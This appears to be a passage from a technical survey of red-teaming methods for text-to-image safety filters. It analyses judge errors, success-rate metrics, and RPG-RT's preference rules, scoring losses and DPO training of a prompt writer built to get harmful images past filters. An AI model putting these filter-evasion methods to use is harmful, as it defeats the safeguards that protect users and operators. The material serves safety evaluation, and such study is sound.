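| Judge | FLUX.1-schnell | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 58.71% | 57.83% | 50.45% |
| LLaVA Guard | 49.64% | 45.41% | 38.00% |
| Google SafeSearch | 1.21% | 1.70% | 1.15% |
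| At least one person | 37.0% | 36.5% | Not tested |
| Majority of people | 11.0% | 12.0% | Not tested |
| All three people | 2.0% | 3.0% | Not tested |

SafeSearch mainly detects adult and violent content, and flags it conservatively, while ADVPIE searches for 11 categories of harm. SafeSearch's low figures therefore do not prove that the other judges were wrong. The human figures are not directly comparable with the automatic ones, because the annotators also had to agree that the prompt looked harmless. They also judged individual prompt-image pairs, while the automatic judges could count a success if any of three images was harmful.

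The ranking of methods was more stable than the rates. On these three systems, ADVPIE came first under every automatic judge. Gemma 3 also guides ADVPIE's search, which might have given the method an unfair advantage under that judge. There is little sign of this on FLUX.1-schnell, where replacing Gemma 3 with LLaVA Guard as the judge lowered ADVPIE's rate by 9.1 percentage points and the rate of ART, which does not use Gemma 3, by 12.5 points.

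All these judges look mainly for harmful content in the picture itself. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers images that are harmful because of how someone could use them, such as forged records or a cheerful poster with dangerous medical advice. Five dedicated safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of these images. General vision-language models did much better when given the prompt, the intended harm and a scoring guide. Three were tested this way on 300 images, and their average scores had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with human ratings.

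### How a judge's errors change the result

If a judge's error rates are known, one can calculate their effect on a success rate. Let h be the true share of harmful images, r the judge's recall, and f the share of harmless images it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = r × h + f × (1 − h)

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the responses from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each red-teaming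 method.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a well-defended service produces a harmful image in 1% of tries, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of harmless images. The measured success rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, and most of the apparent successes are mistakes. A judge with low recall lowers the measured rate by missing real successes. With the precision and recall that Kharlapenko and colleagues measured on DALL·E 3, NudeNet would correctly flag only about 8 of 100 explicit images and wrongly flag about 4 other images.

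### When the judge also guides the search

These calculations assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, but a search can increase them. In RPG-RT, NudeNet classifies images as harmful or not during training, supplies the labels for the scoring model, and scores the final result. If it misclassifies a certain kind of armour as nudity, prompts that produce that armour count as good examples. The prompt writer can then learn to write more of them, and the final evaluation counts the same error as a success.

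Kharlapenko and colleagues found signs of this when they reran RPG-RT against DALL·E 3. Scored with NudeNet, 17 of 33 prompts succeeded, so NudeNet must have flagged at least 17 images. When they rescored the run with Gemini, only 3 of 990 images counted as explicit. The percentages (52% and 0.3%) exaggerate the gap because the first counts prompts and the second counts images, but 17 flagged images against 3 is still a large difference. About two-thirds of NudeNet's flags were correct in the human-labelled sample from the same service, which suggests that its flags were wrong more often on images from a search that rewarded triggering them.

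Their rerun of FGPI gives a cleaner comparison because both figures count prompts. The judge that guided the training found successes for 55 of 75 prompts, while Gemini found them for 5. These were best-effort reproductions by a team with a competing method, and Gemini's criteria were both different and stricter. Using a better judge did not remove the problem in the team's own method, RISE. It uses Gemini to guide its search, and in its best run on DALL·E 3, Gemini counted 24.44% of prompts as successes, while human reviewers confirmed only 13.33%.

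Rescoring with a judge that took no part in the search is therefore a useful check. Yang and colleagues did this for MIND, which also uses NudeNet during the search and for the final scoring. With a detector from Falconsai, MIND's success rate fell from 93.68% to 84.21% against a word list but rose from 80.00% to 86.32% against a text classifier. Raising NudeNet's threshold to 0.4 reduced the rate on the image model SDXL from 97.89% to 78.95%. These results suggest that MIND does more than exploit NudeNet's errors. But a second detector can also make errors. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained another method against a Falconsai detector, and its success rate was 100% when scored by that detector but 0% when scored by Gemini.

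### Per-image and per-prompt success rates

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate depends on how successes are counted. The per-image success rate is the share of all generated images that the judge calls harmful. The per-prompt success rate is the share of test prompts that yield at least one harmful image within a fixed number of tries. The per-prompt rate cannot fall as the number of tries increases, so it means little without that number.

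RPG-RT's results against GuardT2I, a filter that checks prompts before generation, show how far the two rates can differ. RPG-RT made 30 tries for each of 95 test prompts, or 2,850 in total. About 926 tries produced harmful images, a per-image rate of 32.49%, while 86 of the 95 prompts counted as successes, a per-prompt rate of 90.53%.

If every try had the same independent chance of success, 0.3249, the chance of at least one success in 30 tries would be:

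1 − (1 − 0.3249)^30 ≈ 0.99999

If every prompt had the same chance of success, all 95 should have succeeded at least once, but nine failed in all 30 tries. Successes therefore cluster in some prompts. The average number of tries needed for a first success fits this pattern. It was 6.58, counting prompts that never succeeded as 30, compared with about 3.1 if the chances were equal. A tester who saw only the per-image rate might think every prompt worked about a third of the time, and one who saw only the per-prompt rate would not know that two-thirds of the tries failed.

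The kind of filter affects this clustering. MMA-Diffusion, a white-box method, had a per-image rate of 19.86% against a word list and 14.91% against Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter. Its per-prompt rates were in the opposite order, at 35.79% and 89.47%. This is probably because a word list blocks a prompt containing a forbidden word on all 30 tries, while an image filter checks a new image each time and may let at least one through.

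Repeated tries can also make a method look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study of language models in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first was allowed 392 responses per prompt and needed only one to succeed, while the second was allowed a single response. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own experiment, they sent 160 unmodified requests to the language model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with settings that made its responses highly varied. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. A fair test of a rewriting method should therefore include the original prompts, repeated equally often.

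### One method, two very different scores

MMA-Diffusion's results against a word list show why figures from different papers are hard to compare. Cao and colleagues report success on 35.79% of prompts, while Yang and colleagues report 96.84%, or 92 of 95. Both teams used the same published word list and NudeNet labels, and both chose 95 I2P prompts with high nudity scores, so the remaining differences between their tests are easy to overlook.

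| Part of the test | Cao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| What counts as a success | Per-image rate, and at least one harmful image in 30 tries | A prompt succeeds once NudeNet flags an image |
| Tries for MMA-Diffusion | 30 images per test prompt | "Comparable query settings", with no number |
| Version of MMA-Diffusion | Changes to text only | Not specified |

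None of these differences clearly explains the gap. Counting by prompt raises the result of Cao and colleagues from 19.86% to 35.79%, still far below 96.84%. More tries would help only if the remaining prompts could get past the word list. The two image models are closely related, so the change of model also seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. The two teams may have run MMA-Diffusion in ways that produced different numbers of forbidden words, but neither paper gives enough detail to check.

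There is no simple way to convert scores between the papers either. SneakyPrompt scored 50.53% per prompt in the tests by Cao and colleagues but only 29.47% in those by Yang and colleagues. It ranks above MMA-Diffusion on this filter in one paper and far below it in the other.

When a language model writes the prompts, its instructions can also affect the success rate. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 tests on language models and changed only the instructions to the model writing the prompts. Instructions with examples tended to give higher success rates, while instructions that defined the harm tended to give lower ones. A reproduction with slightly different instructions may therefore get a different result.

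### Similarity, image quality and fluency

Besides the success rate, researchers usually report whether a method keeps the requested scene, produces decent pictures and writes natural prompts.

The first is CLIP similarity. Cao and colleagues compare each image with five reference images that an undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the original prompt, while Yang and colleagues compare each successful image with the original text. Image comparisons give values around 0.7 and text comparisons around 0.3, but this does not mean that Yang and colleagues' images match the requests less well. Cao and colleagues say that even unrelated pictures have a similarity of about 0.5, and they consider a value near 0.65 too low when they test a weaker version of their method. By that standard, their full method also falls short against AdvUnlearn, a concept removal method, where its similarity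 is 0.643.

The second measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the averages of these numbers (μ) and the way they vary together (their covariance, Σ):

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. If each picture had only one number, FID would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike.

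Yang and colleagues use FID to measure image quality, while Cao and colleagues use it to measure how much of the original content remains. It measures neither very well here. The reference images come from an old version of Stable Diffusion, so a newer model could score worse even if its pictures are better. FID also compares whole sets of images, so it does not measure whether each picture matches its own prompt. Small sets make FID unreliable and tend to inflate it. On commercial services, Cao and colleagues used only ten test prompts, which gives at most 300 images per method, and refusals reduce that number.

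The third measure is perplexity. For a prompt of n words, or word fragments, a language model estimates the probability p of each one given those before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Against the word list, RPG-RT's prompts averaged 13.67 and Ring-A-Bell's averaged 7,306.63. Cao and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of stealth, but a fluent sentence can be an open request for forbidden content, and repetitive text can also score low. Perplexity also depends on the language model and the prompts. Ring-A-Bell averages about 7,300 in this test, 10,556 in Yang and colleagues' test, and 70,000 in Chin and colleagues' test.

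Averages over successes alone can mislead too, because a weak method may succeed only on the easiest prompts. In Yang and colleagues' overall results, MMA-Diffusion has a higher CLIP similarity than MIND (0.3345 against 0.3001). On the prompts where both methods succeeded, MIND has the higher similarity (0.3159 against 0.3045).

Yang and colleagues also use a stricter criterion, which counts an image only if the detector flags it and its CLIP similarity to the original prompt is at least 0.26. This excludes harmful images that have little to do with the request. With Llama as the prompt writer, the stricter criterion lowered MIND's success rate from 97.89% to 95.79% on SDXL and from 70.52% to 57.89% on Google's Gemini-3-pro. Against a combination of Safe Latent Diffusion and an image filter, the rate fell from 46.32% to 36.84%.

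The criterion improves on counting any harmful image, but it has the same weakness as CLIP similarity, so a picture with the requested nudity can pass even if the setting is wrong. Yang and colleagues report the stricter results only for MIND, so it is unclear whether the criterion would widen or narrow MIND's lead over other methods.

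## How rules turn a system's responses into preferences

Most of the search methods described so far give each response a score and try to raise it. RPG-RT, which Cao and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025, instead compares responses with each other. A language model (the prompt writer) writes 30 versions of each test prompt and sends them to the service. A detector labels every returned image as harmful or harmless. Fixed rules then determine which of two versions of the same test prompt did better.

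Each decision gives a preference pair. Direct preference optimisation trains the prompt writer on these pairs, making it more likely to produce the preferred version and less likely to produce the other. Comparing responses also lets the tester use refusals, which have no image to score but can still lose a comparison.

### The rules

RPG-RT has three rules:

- A version that produced a harmful image ranks above a version that the service refused.
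- A version that produced a harmful image ranks above a version that produced a harmless one.
- If both versions produced harmful images, or both produced harmless ones, the version with the higher score wins.

The score combines the harmfulness of the image with the similarity between the rest of the image and the original request. It only ranks images within the same class, so a harmful image that barely resembles the request still ranks above a harmless one with a very high score. The rules do not rank refusals against each other or against harmless images.

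The number of preference pairs depends on the mix of responses. With r refusals, s harmless images and h harmful ones, it is:

pairs = h × (r + s) + s(s − 1)/2 + h(h − 1)/2

Thirty versions of a prompt can form 435 pairs. If the service refuses 20 versions, draws harmless images for eight and draws harmful images for two, the rules order 85 of those pairs: 56 that match a harmful image with a harmless image or a refusal, 28 that match two harmless images, and one that matches the two harmful images. If the service refuses 29 versions, the rules order 29 pairs when the only image is harmful and none when it is harmless.

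The formula also shows that the score matters most when the system is weakly defended. With 29 harmful images and one refusal, for example, the rules order all 435 pairs and the score decides 406 of them, so the prompt writer learns mostly from the score. When a system is well defended, a few harmful images can supply most of the pairs.

A pair can also be wrong by chance, because the rules compare individual responses and an image model can produce a different image on each try. Suppose one version produces a harmful image 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. If each is tried once, only the better version succeeds in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, and only the worse version succeeds in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. When exactly one succeeds, the rules rank the worse version higher about 22% of the time. Training on many pairs reduces the effect of these mistakes.

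### Why refusals and harmless images stay unranked

Cao and colleagues argue against ranking a harmless image above a refusal, because a refusal suggests that the prompt led to harmful content, or would have, which is part of what the tester wants. A prompt that yields a harmless image may have lost that content in the rewriting. Such a prompt did get past the filters, and they say that earlier work, including SneakyPrompt, assumed that this result should rank higher than a refusal.

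An extra rule favouring harmless images over refusals could dominate the training data. In the example with 20 refusals, eight harmless images and two harmful ones, it would add 160 pairs to the existing 85. Most of the data would then reward the prompt writer for avoiding refusals, and the simplest way to do that is to write bland prompts. The opposite rule would be no better, because it would reward prompts for being refused.

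The researchers' reasoning fits filters that check finished images better than filters that check text, which can refuse a prompt before the image model runs. Unlike ADVPIE, RPG-RT does not assume that either kind was responsible, so it suits a tester who does not know where the filters are.

Refused prompts still count against the prompt writer, because they lose to every harmful image and can never win. Harmless images lose to the same harmful images, and their wins and losses against each other cancel out, so on average they have the same balance of wins and losses as refusals. Unlike refusals, the highest-scoring harmless images can win some comparisons against other harmless images. If a test prompt produces no harmful images, it contributes only comparisons between harmless images.

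Cao and colleagues argue for this part of the method but did not test it experimentally. They tested changes to the scoring model and the weight given to similarity, but they did not compare their rules with a version that ranks harmless images above refusals.

### Separating harm from the rest of the picture

To compare two images of the same class, RPG-RT has to measure how harmful each one is and how well it preserves the request. CLIP similarity combines the two in one score. This is a particular problem for RPG-RT because its reference images come from an undefended model and normally contain the harmful content, so an image could gain similarity by matching either the harm or the setting.

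The scoring model separates harm from the rest of an image's content by adding one small trainable layer to CLIP's image encoder, which stays unchanged. The layer converts the image's CLIP embedding into a harm grade from 0 to 1 and a vector that describes everything else.

The earlier example with entries for "street", "crowd" and "violence" shows the intended effect. Ordinary cosine similarity ranked the peaceful picture, (2, 2, 0), above the violent one, (2, 1, 2). An ideal scoring model would treat the last entry as harm and compare only the first two with those of the reference image, (2, 2, 1). The peaceful picture would then score 0 for harm and 1 for similarity, and the violent one would score 2 for harm and 6 / (√5 × √8), or about 0.95, for similarity. The tester could now see that the second picture is far more violent and keeps most of the scene.

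Real embeddings have no single entry for violence, so the layer has to learn which combination of entries corresponds to harm. To train the layer, RPG-RT randomly picks one harmless and one harmful image from the rewritten versions of each test prompt and treats them as the same scene with and without the harmful content.

That is only roughly true. Two rewrites of a request for a beach scene might produce a harmless image of a beach and a harmful one of a bedroom. The training would then teach the scoring model to ignore the change of setting, even though that change should affect the score.

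### The four losses

Cao and colleagues train the scoring model to minimize the sum of four equally weighted losses. For the i-th of n test prompts, let Sᵢ be the CLIP embedding of the harmless image and Hᵢ that of the harmful one. Let harm(x) be the harm grade of an image and rest(x) the vector for its other content.

The first loss teaches the model to give the harmful image the higher grade:

L_harm = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(harm(Hᵢ) − harm(Sᵢ))

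Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which estimates the strengths of items from paired comparisons. It is often used for sports teams as well as for preferences. If two items have strengths a and b, the model gives the probability that the first wins as:

P(first wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b)

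Equal grades give a probability of 50%. If the harmful image has a grade of 0.8 and the harmless one 0.3, the probability is σ(0.5), or about 62%, and the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47. If the grades are swapped, the probability falls to 38% and the loss rises to 0.97. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the harmful image's grade relative to the harmless one's. Since both grades lie between 0 and 1, the probability cannot exceed σ(1), about 73%, but the model can still rank every pair correctly.

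The second loss keeps harm out of the description of the remaining content:

L_inno = (1/n) × Σ |rest(Hᵢ) − rest(Sᵢ)|²

The loss is small when the harmful and harmless images for the same prompt have nearly the same vector. On its own, it has a useless solution, because a model that gave every image the same vector would reduce it to zero.

The third loss rules out that solution by requiring the vectors to reflect how similar different scenes are. For each pair of test prompts, i and j, it takes the ordinary CLIP similarity of their harmless images as the correct answer:

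L_sim = 1/(n(n − 1)/2) × Σ [cos(rest(Aᵢ), rest(Bⱼ)) − cos(Sᵢ, Sⱼ)]²

The sum covers every pair of prompts and all four ways of choosing the harmless or harmful image for A and B. Suppose a harmless beach image and a harmless street image have a CLIP similarity of 0.55. Nude scenes on the same beach and street might score higher because both contain nudity. L_sim trains the model to give them 0.55 as well. This removes the effect of shared harm but leaves any other errors in CLIP's similarity scores for the harmless images.

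The fourth loss discourages the model from throwing information away. A second small layer, g, tries to reconstruct the original CLIP embedding from the harm grade and the other vector:

L_rec = (1/2n) × Σ |g(harm(x), rest(x)) − x|²

This sum runs over all 2n training images. If the scoring model discarded the difference between a beach and a bedroom, for instance, g could not recover it and the loss would increase.

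### Combining harm and similarity

To score a new image, RPG-RT compares its content vector with those of K reference images and averages the results:

similarity = (1/K) × Σ cos(rest(image), rest(referenceₖ))

It then adds this to the harm grade:

score = harm + c × similarity

The weight c determines how much harm the tester will give up for a closer match. Cao and colleagues use c = 2, so a 0.1 increase in similarity counts as much as a 0.2 increase in harm.

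Suppose a prompt writer produces six versions of one test prompt, with these results:

| Version | Response | Harm | Similarity | Score with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | – | – | – |
| B | Refusal | – | – | – |
| C | Harmless image | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | Harmless image | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| E | Harmful image | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| F | Harmful image | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Six versions form 15 pairs, and the rules order 10 of them. E and F each rank above A, B, C and D, which gives eight ordered pairs. The other two are D above C and F above E. The rules don't order the remaining five pairs, which are A with B and each of the two refusals with each of the two harmless images.

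F comes first even though its image is less severe than E's, because it preserves more of the request. The scores of E and F are equal when 0.8 + 0.5c = 0.7 + 0.7c, so E would rank above F if c were below 0.5. No value of c could move D above E, because the rules rank by class before score.

The similarity term keeps the prompt writer from learning to produce one kind of harmful picture for every request, or simply the most harmful picture possible. A tester looking for the worst image a service can produce would need a smaller c than one checking whether the service will carry out a particular request.

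### What changing the weight and the losses does

Cao and colleagues tried five values of c, then removed each loss in turn. They appear to have used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in image filter, since the default result is identical to their nudity result on that system. The success rates below are per image, and a lower FID means a closer match to the reference images.

| Version of RPG-RT | Success rate | CLIP similarity | FID |
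|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 77.72% | 0.657 | 107.67 |
| c = 1.5 | 47.26% | 0.683 | 77.35 |
| c = 2 (default) | 43.16% | 0.700 | 76.18 |
| c = 2.5 | 31.86% | 0.727 | 65.39 |
| c = 3 | 23.05% | 0.739 | 68.42 |
| Default without L_harm | 25.16% | 0.729 | 69.54 |
| Default without L_inno | 60.00% | 0.648 | 100.21 |
| Default without L_sim | 34.67% | 0.722 | 67.69 |
| Default without L_rec | 30.53% | 0.738 | 69.23 |

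As the weight c rises from 1 to 3, the success rate falls from 77.72% to 23.05% while CLIP similarity rises. More than half of the drop comes between 1 and 1.5. RPG-RT's success rate therefore depends partly on the chosen weight, and a developer who saw only the 77.72% would judge the same filter very differently from one who saw only the 23.05%.

The choice of c also affects comparisons with other methods. At the default setting, RPG-RT's images match the references less closely than MMA-Diffusion's, which have a CLIP similarity of 0.755 on this filter. This lower similarity could account for some of RPG-RT's lead of about 28 percentage points in success rate. With c = 3, RPG-RT's similarity rises to 0.739 and its lead shrinks to about eight points, with a success rate of 23.05% compared with MMA-Diffusion's 14.91%.

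Removing L_harm lowers the success rate to 25.16%. Some attacks still succeed because the detector still identifies harmful images and the rules still rank them above everything else. Only the ranking within each class gets worse. Without a meaningful harm grade, it depends mostly on similarity, as it does when c is large, and the result is close to the one for c = 3.

Removing L_inno has the opposite effect, raising the success rate to 60% but lowering similarity to 0.648 and sharply increasing FID. Without L_inno, the content vector can include harm, so a picture can score high on similarity by sharing the harmful content of the reference images. The full method with c = 1 does better on both success rate and similarity, which is good evidence that L_inno is useful.

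The evidence for the other two losses is weaker. Cao and colleagues conclude that all four are essential because removing L_sim or L_rec lowers the success rate. But removing either one also increases similarity, as does raising c, so it is fairer to compare each reduced version with the full method at a similar level of similarity. Linear interpolation between the full method's results for neighbouring values of c gives an expected success rate of about 34% at the similarity reached without L_sim, almost the same as the actual 34.67%. At the similarity reached without L_rec, the expected rate is about 24%, below the actual 30.53%.

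These estimates are rough, and the published results do not report how much success rates vary between runs. FID is also slightly worse without L_rec than with the full method at c = 2.5 or 3. A tester might get much the same effect as L_sim and L_rec by adjusting c, though the results do not show that L_sim and L_rec are useless.

### How accurate the scoring model is

Cao and colleagues tested the scoring model on images that it had not seen in training and report an average F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

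F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means the model flagged every harmful image and no harmless ones. The test used the detector's own labels as the correct answers, so it measures agreement with the detector, including its mistakes.

The test also used a separate threshold for each original prompt, chosen to maximize the difference between the share of harmful images flagged and the share of harmless images flagged. Separate thresholds make sense for RPG-RT, which only compares versions of the same prompt, but choosing them using the labels can raise the score. F1 also depends on how common harmful images are. A model that labeled every image harmful would score 0.67 if half of them were harmful and 0.95 if 90% were. Cao and colleagues do not report this share, so it is hard to tell how much better 0.91 is than the score from labeling every image harmful.

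A more basic limitation is that F1 measures how well the scoring model separates harmful images from harmless ones, and the rules already use the detector's labels for that. The rules use the scoring model to order images within a class, for example to decide which of two harmful images is worse, and F1 does not measure how well it does this.

The training data does not directly teach the model to grade severity, since every pair contains one harmless and one harmful image. L_harm pushes the grades of all harmful images towards 1 and those of all harmless images towards 0. The model may still learn to give more severe images higher grades, because they may differ more from harmless ones in CLIP's embeddings. Success drops without L_harm, which suggests that the grades contain useful information. To find out whether they measure severity, people would have to judge which image is more severe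 in pairs of harmful images and compare their rankings with the model's.

### When successes are rare or absent

The rules can produce preference pairs only if the responses vary. If the service refuses every version of every test prompt, there are no pairs and training stops. Cao and colleagues suggest adding milder prompts or changing sensitive words, so a person has to help the method start.

If the service returns only harmless images, the rules could rank them by score, but the scoring model would have no harmful images to train on. The researchers suggest training it on artificial pairs instead, using an open image model to make harmless and harmful versions of the same scene. They did not need either solution, because even the commercial services they tested returned some images of each class, according to NudeNet.

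That last condition matters because a stricter judge might have found almost no harmful images. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used such a judge to rescore their rerun against DALL·E 3, only three images counted as explicit, so at least 30 of the 33 test prompts had no harmful image. Those prompts could supply only comparisons between harmless images, and the scoring model that made the comparisons had at most three real examples of harm.

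When Kharlapenko and colleagues also replaced NudeNet with the stricter judge during training, the share of explicit images rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. Better labels evidently helped, but the rate remained low.

The researchers who developed RISE argue that RPG-RT depends heavily on its test prompts. RPG-RT's rewrites of the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for prompts that RISE wrote from the same starting point. When the researchers replaced the original test prompts with simpler ones, RPG-RT had no successes under the stricter judge.

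The rules may contribute to this. They compare only versions of the same test prompt, and images that resemble the original request score higher. A version that takes a completely different approach can win by producing a harmful image, but it loses to any version whose harmful image scores higher. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not vary c, however, so their results cannot separate the effect of the rules from the tendencies of the language model that writes the prompts.

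### Hand-written rules and learned preferences

Cao and colleagues wrote their rules by hand. The usual alternative is to learn preferences from people. Developers of image models show people two pictures for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. Many reward models use the same Bradley-Terry loss as RPG-RT's scoring model, but RPG-RT's preferences come from a detector's labels instead of from people.

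Rules are cheap and easy to inspect. A tester can see why one prompt ranked above another, and nobody has to label thousands of disturbing pictures. Learned preferences can capture distinctions that are hard to write as rules, but they need data and may reflect the tastes of the people who supplied it.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, combine the two approaches for ordinary images. A vision-language model examines 256 pairs of pictures, explains why people might have preferred one of each pair, and turns its explanations into written rules. A rule might require the picture to show the right number of objects, for instance. Another vision-language model estimates the probability that an image satisfies each rule. The overall score is a weighted sum:

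score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₂₀ × s₂₀

Each s is the probability for one rule, and each w is a weight learned from the human preferences. The learning method, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, gives a weight of zero to rules that add little. The system keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights. It then writes new rules to cover the pairs that these rank wrongly, and repeats the process for 10 rounds.

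The researchers tested the learned rules on 1,000 image pairs from MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rules agreed with people on 62.5% of pairs, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, a reward model trained on a much larger collection of preferences. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 agreed with people more often, at 74.0% compared with 63.9% for the rules. The larger collection therefore helped more on images like those in the training set than on other images. The difference on MMRB2 is small for a test of this size, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

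Learning which rules to keep and how much to weight them improved results. AutoRule, an earlier method that also extracts rules from explanations but weights them equally, reached 59.1% with the same judge. Learning the weights, restricting them to positive values, and repeatedly correcting mistakes raised this to 61.3%. Choosing more varied initial pairs produced the rest of the gain. The benefit was smaller with a stronger judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 70.8% by comparing images directly and between 70.8% and 71.4% with learned rules.

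In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that writes new criteria and weights for each prompt, then scores both images on each criterion. It reached 72.0% on MMRB2, compared with 60.2% for HPSv3 in the same study. Much of this gap comes from a better starting model, which scored 66.9% before any training on criteria. The researchers warn that their model may have inherited biases from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the criteria in its training data.

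None of this directly tests red-teaming, where the aim is to find failures rather than attractive pictures. It is also more relevant to some of RPG-RT's rules than to others. Ranking a harmful image above a refusal follows from the purpose of the test, so asking people for their preferences would add little. Ranking within each class, however, requires judgements about how severe an image is and how much similarity should count. Cao and colleagues settled the second by choosing a single value of c.

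Human preferences could set that weight instead. People would compare pairs of harmful images from the same request, and logistic regression would find the weights that best predict their choices:

P(first preferred) = σ(w₁ × difference in harm + w₂ × difference in similarity)

The value of c would then be w₂ / w₁. AutoRubric-T2I learned 20 weights from only 256 pairs, so learning two might take few labels. The learned value would probably not suit every test, though. Kao and colleagues caution that their weights may not carry over to unusual kinds of image, and a weight learned from nudity might be wrong for trademarks or violence. RPG-RT's default of 2 already has this problem, since it comes from tests on nudity with one filter.

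Training on a learned score can also make an image model worse at following prompts. Kao and colleagues trained a model to maximise its HPSv3 score and found that it added a person to a scene that should have contained only a hat and a snowball, yet the picture still scored highly. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a test of how well models follow instructions, this training lowered the model's result from 61.0% to 58.8%, while training with the learned rules raised it to 62.7%.

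RPG-RT's rules limit this kind of failure because a harmless image can't rank above a harmful one, whatever its score. They don't help if the detector wrongly labels a harmless image as harmful.

Comparing images in pairs may also help. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that the image model FLUX.1-dev, when trained on pairwise preferences, scored 5.84% higher overall on UniGenBench than the best version trained to maximise a score. But the pairwise version also used a different reward model, which generates reasoning before giving a judgement, so the gain may not come from the comparisons alone.

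RPG-RT's comparisons also ignore the size of a difference. A harmless image that scores 1.301 beats one that scores 1.300, and this pair gets the same label as a pair in which a harmful image beats a refusal. Kan and colleagues found a related problem. Their training method could magnify tiny differences between rewards into strong training signals, so they ignored groups of responses whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a minimum score difference to RPG-RT's third rule would be simple, and would discard the comparisons in which the scoring model has the least basis for preferring one image.

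## How the preferences train the prompt writer and how other signals compare

Once the rules have ordered the responses, RPG-RT trains the prompt writer on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Before 2023, developers usually trained a separate reward model first, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores.

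### The DPO loss

For a test prompt x, let w be the rewritten version that the rules prefer and l the other one. The current prompt writer produces w with probability π(w|x). A frozen copy of the writer, saved before training, produces it with probability π₀(w|x). The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))])

Each ratio measures how much training has changed the probability of one version. A ratio of 2 means the writer is now twice as likely as the frozen copy to produce that version. The loss falls when the ratio for w grows relative to the ratio for l. As in the scoring model, σ turns the difference into a probability, here the probability that w beats l.

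The constant β, which has nothing to do with the β in ICER or DREAM, controls how far the writer moves from the frozen copy. It comes from the problem that DPO solves, which is to earn a high reward r without straying too far from the original model. The best solution to that problem is:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But solving the equation for the reward gives:

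r(y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β × log Z

Z is the same for both versions of a test prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r(w) − r(l)), gives the DPO loss, which uses the prompt writer's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model.

### What one pair changes

Suppose the service refuses version A of a test prompt and draws a harmful image for version F, so the rules prefer F. Suppose also that the frozen copy is twice as likely to write A as F. Before training, the writer is identical to the copy, so the ratio of the writer's probability to the copy's is 1 for both versions, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A's higher starting probability does not affect the loss, which depends only on how the writer's probabilities have changed from the copy's.

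If training then doubles the probability of F and halves that of A, the writer is twice as likely to write F as A. The ratio of new to old probability is 2 for F and 1/2 for A, so the logarithms of these ratios differ by log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the preference probability is σ(0.139), or about 0.53, and the loss is about 0.63, so this fourfold shift has reduced the loss only slightly. For the preference probability to reach 90%, the ratio for F would have to be 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times the ratio for A.

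That number is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If each version has 40 fragments, it is enough for every fragment of F to become about 32% more likely and every fragment of A about 24% less likely. With β = 0.5, the required factor would be only 81, and the training signal would weaken much sooner. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a prompt writer with the same loss, using β = 0.1. It reports that fewer prompts got past the filters as β rose above 0.05, which fits this explanation.

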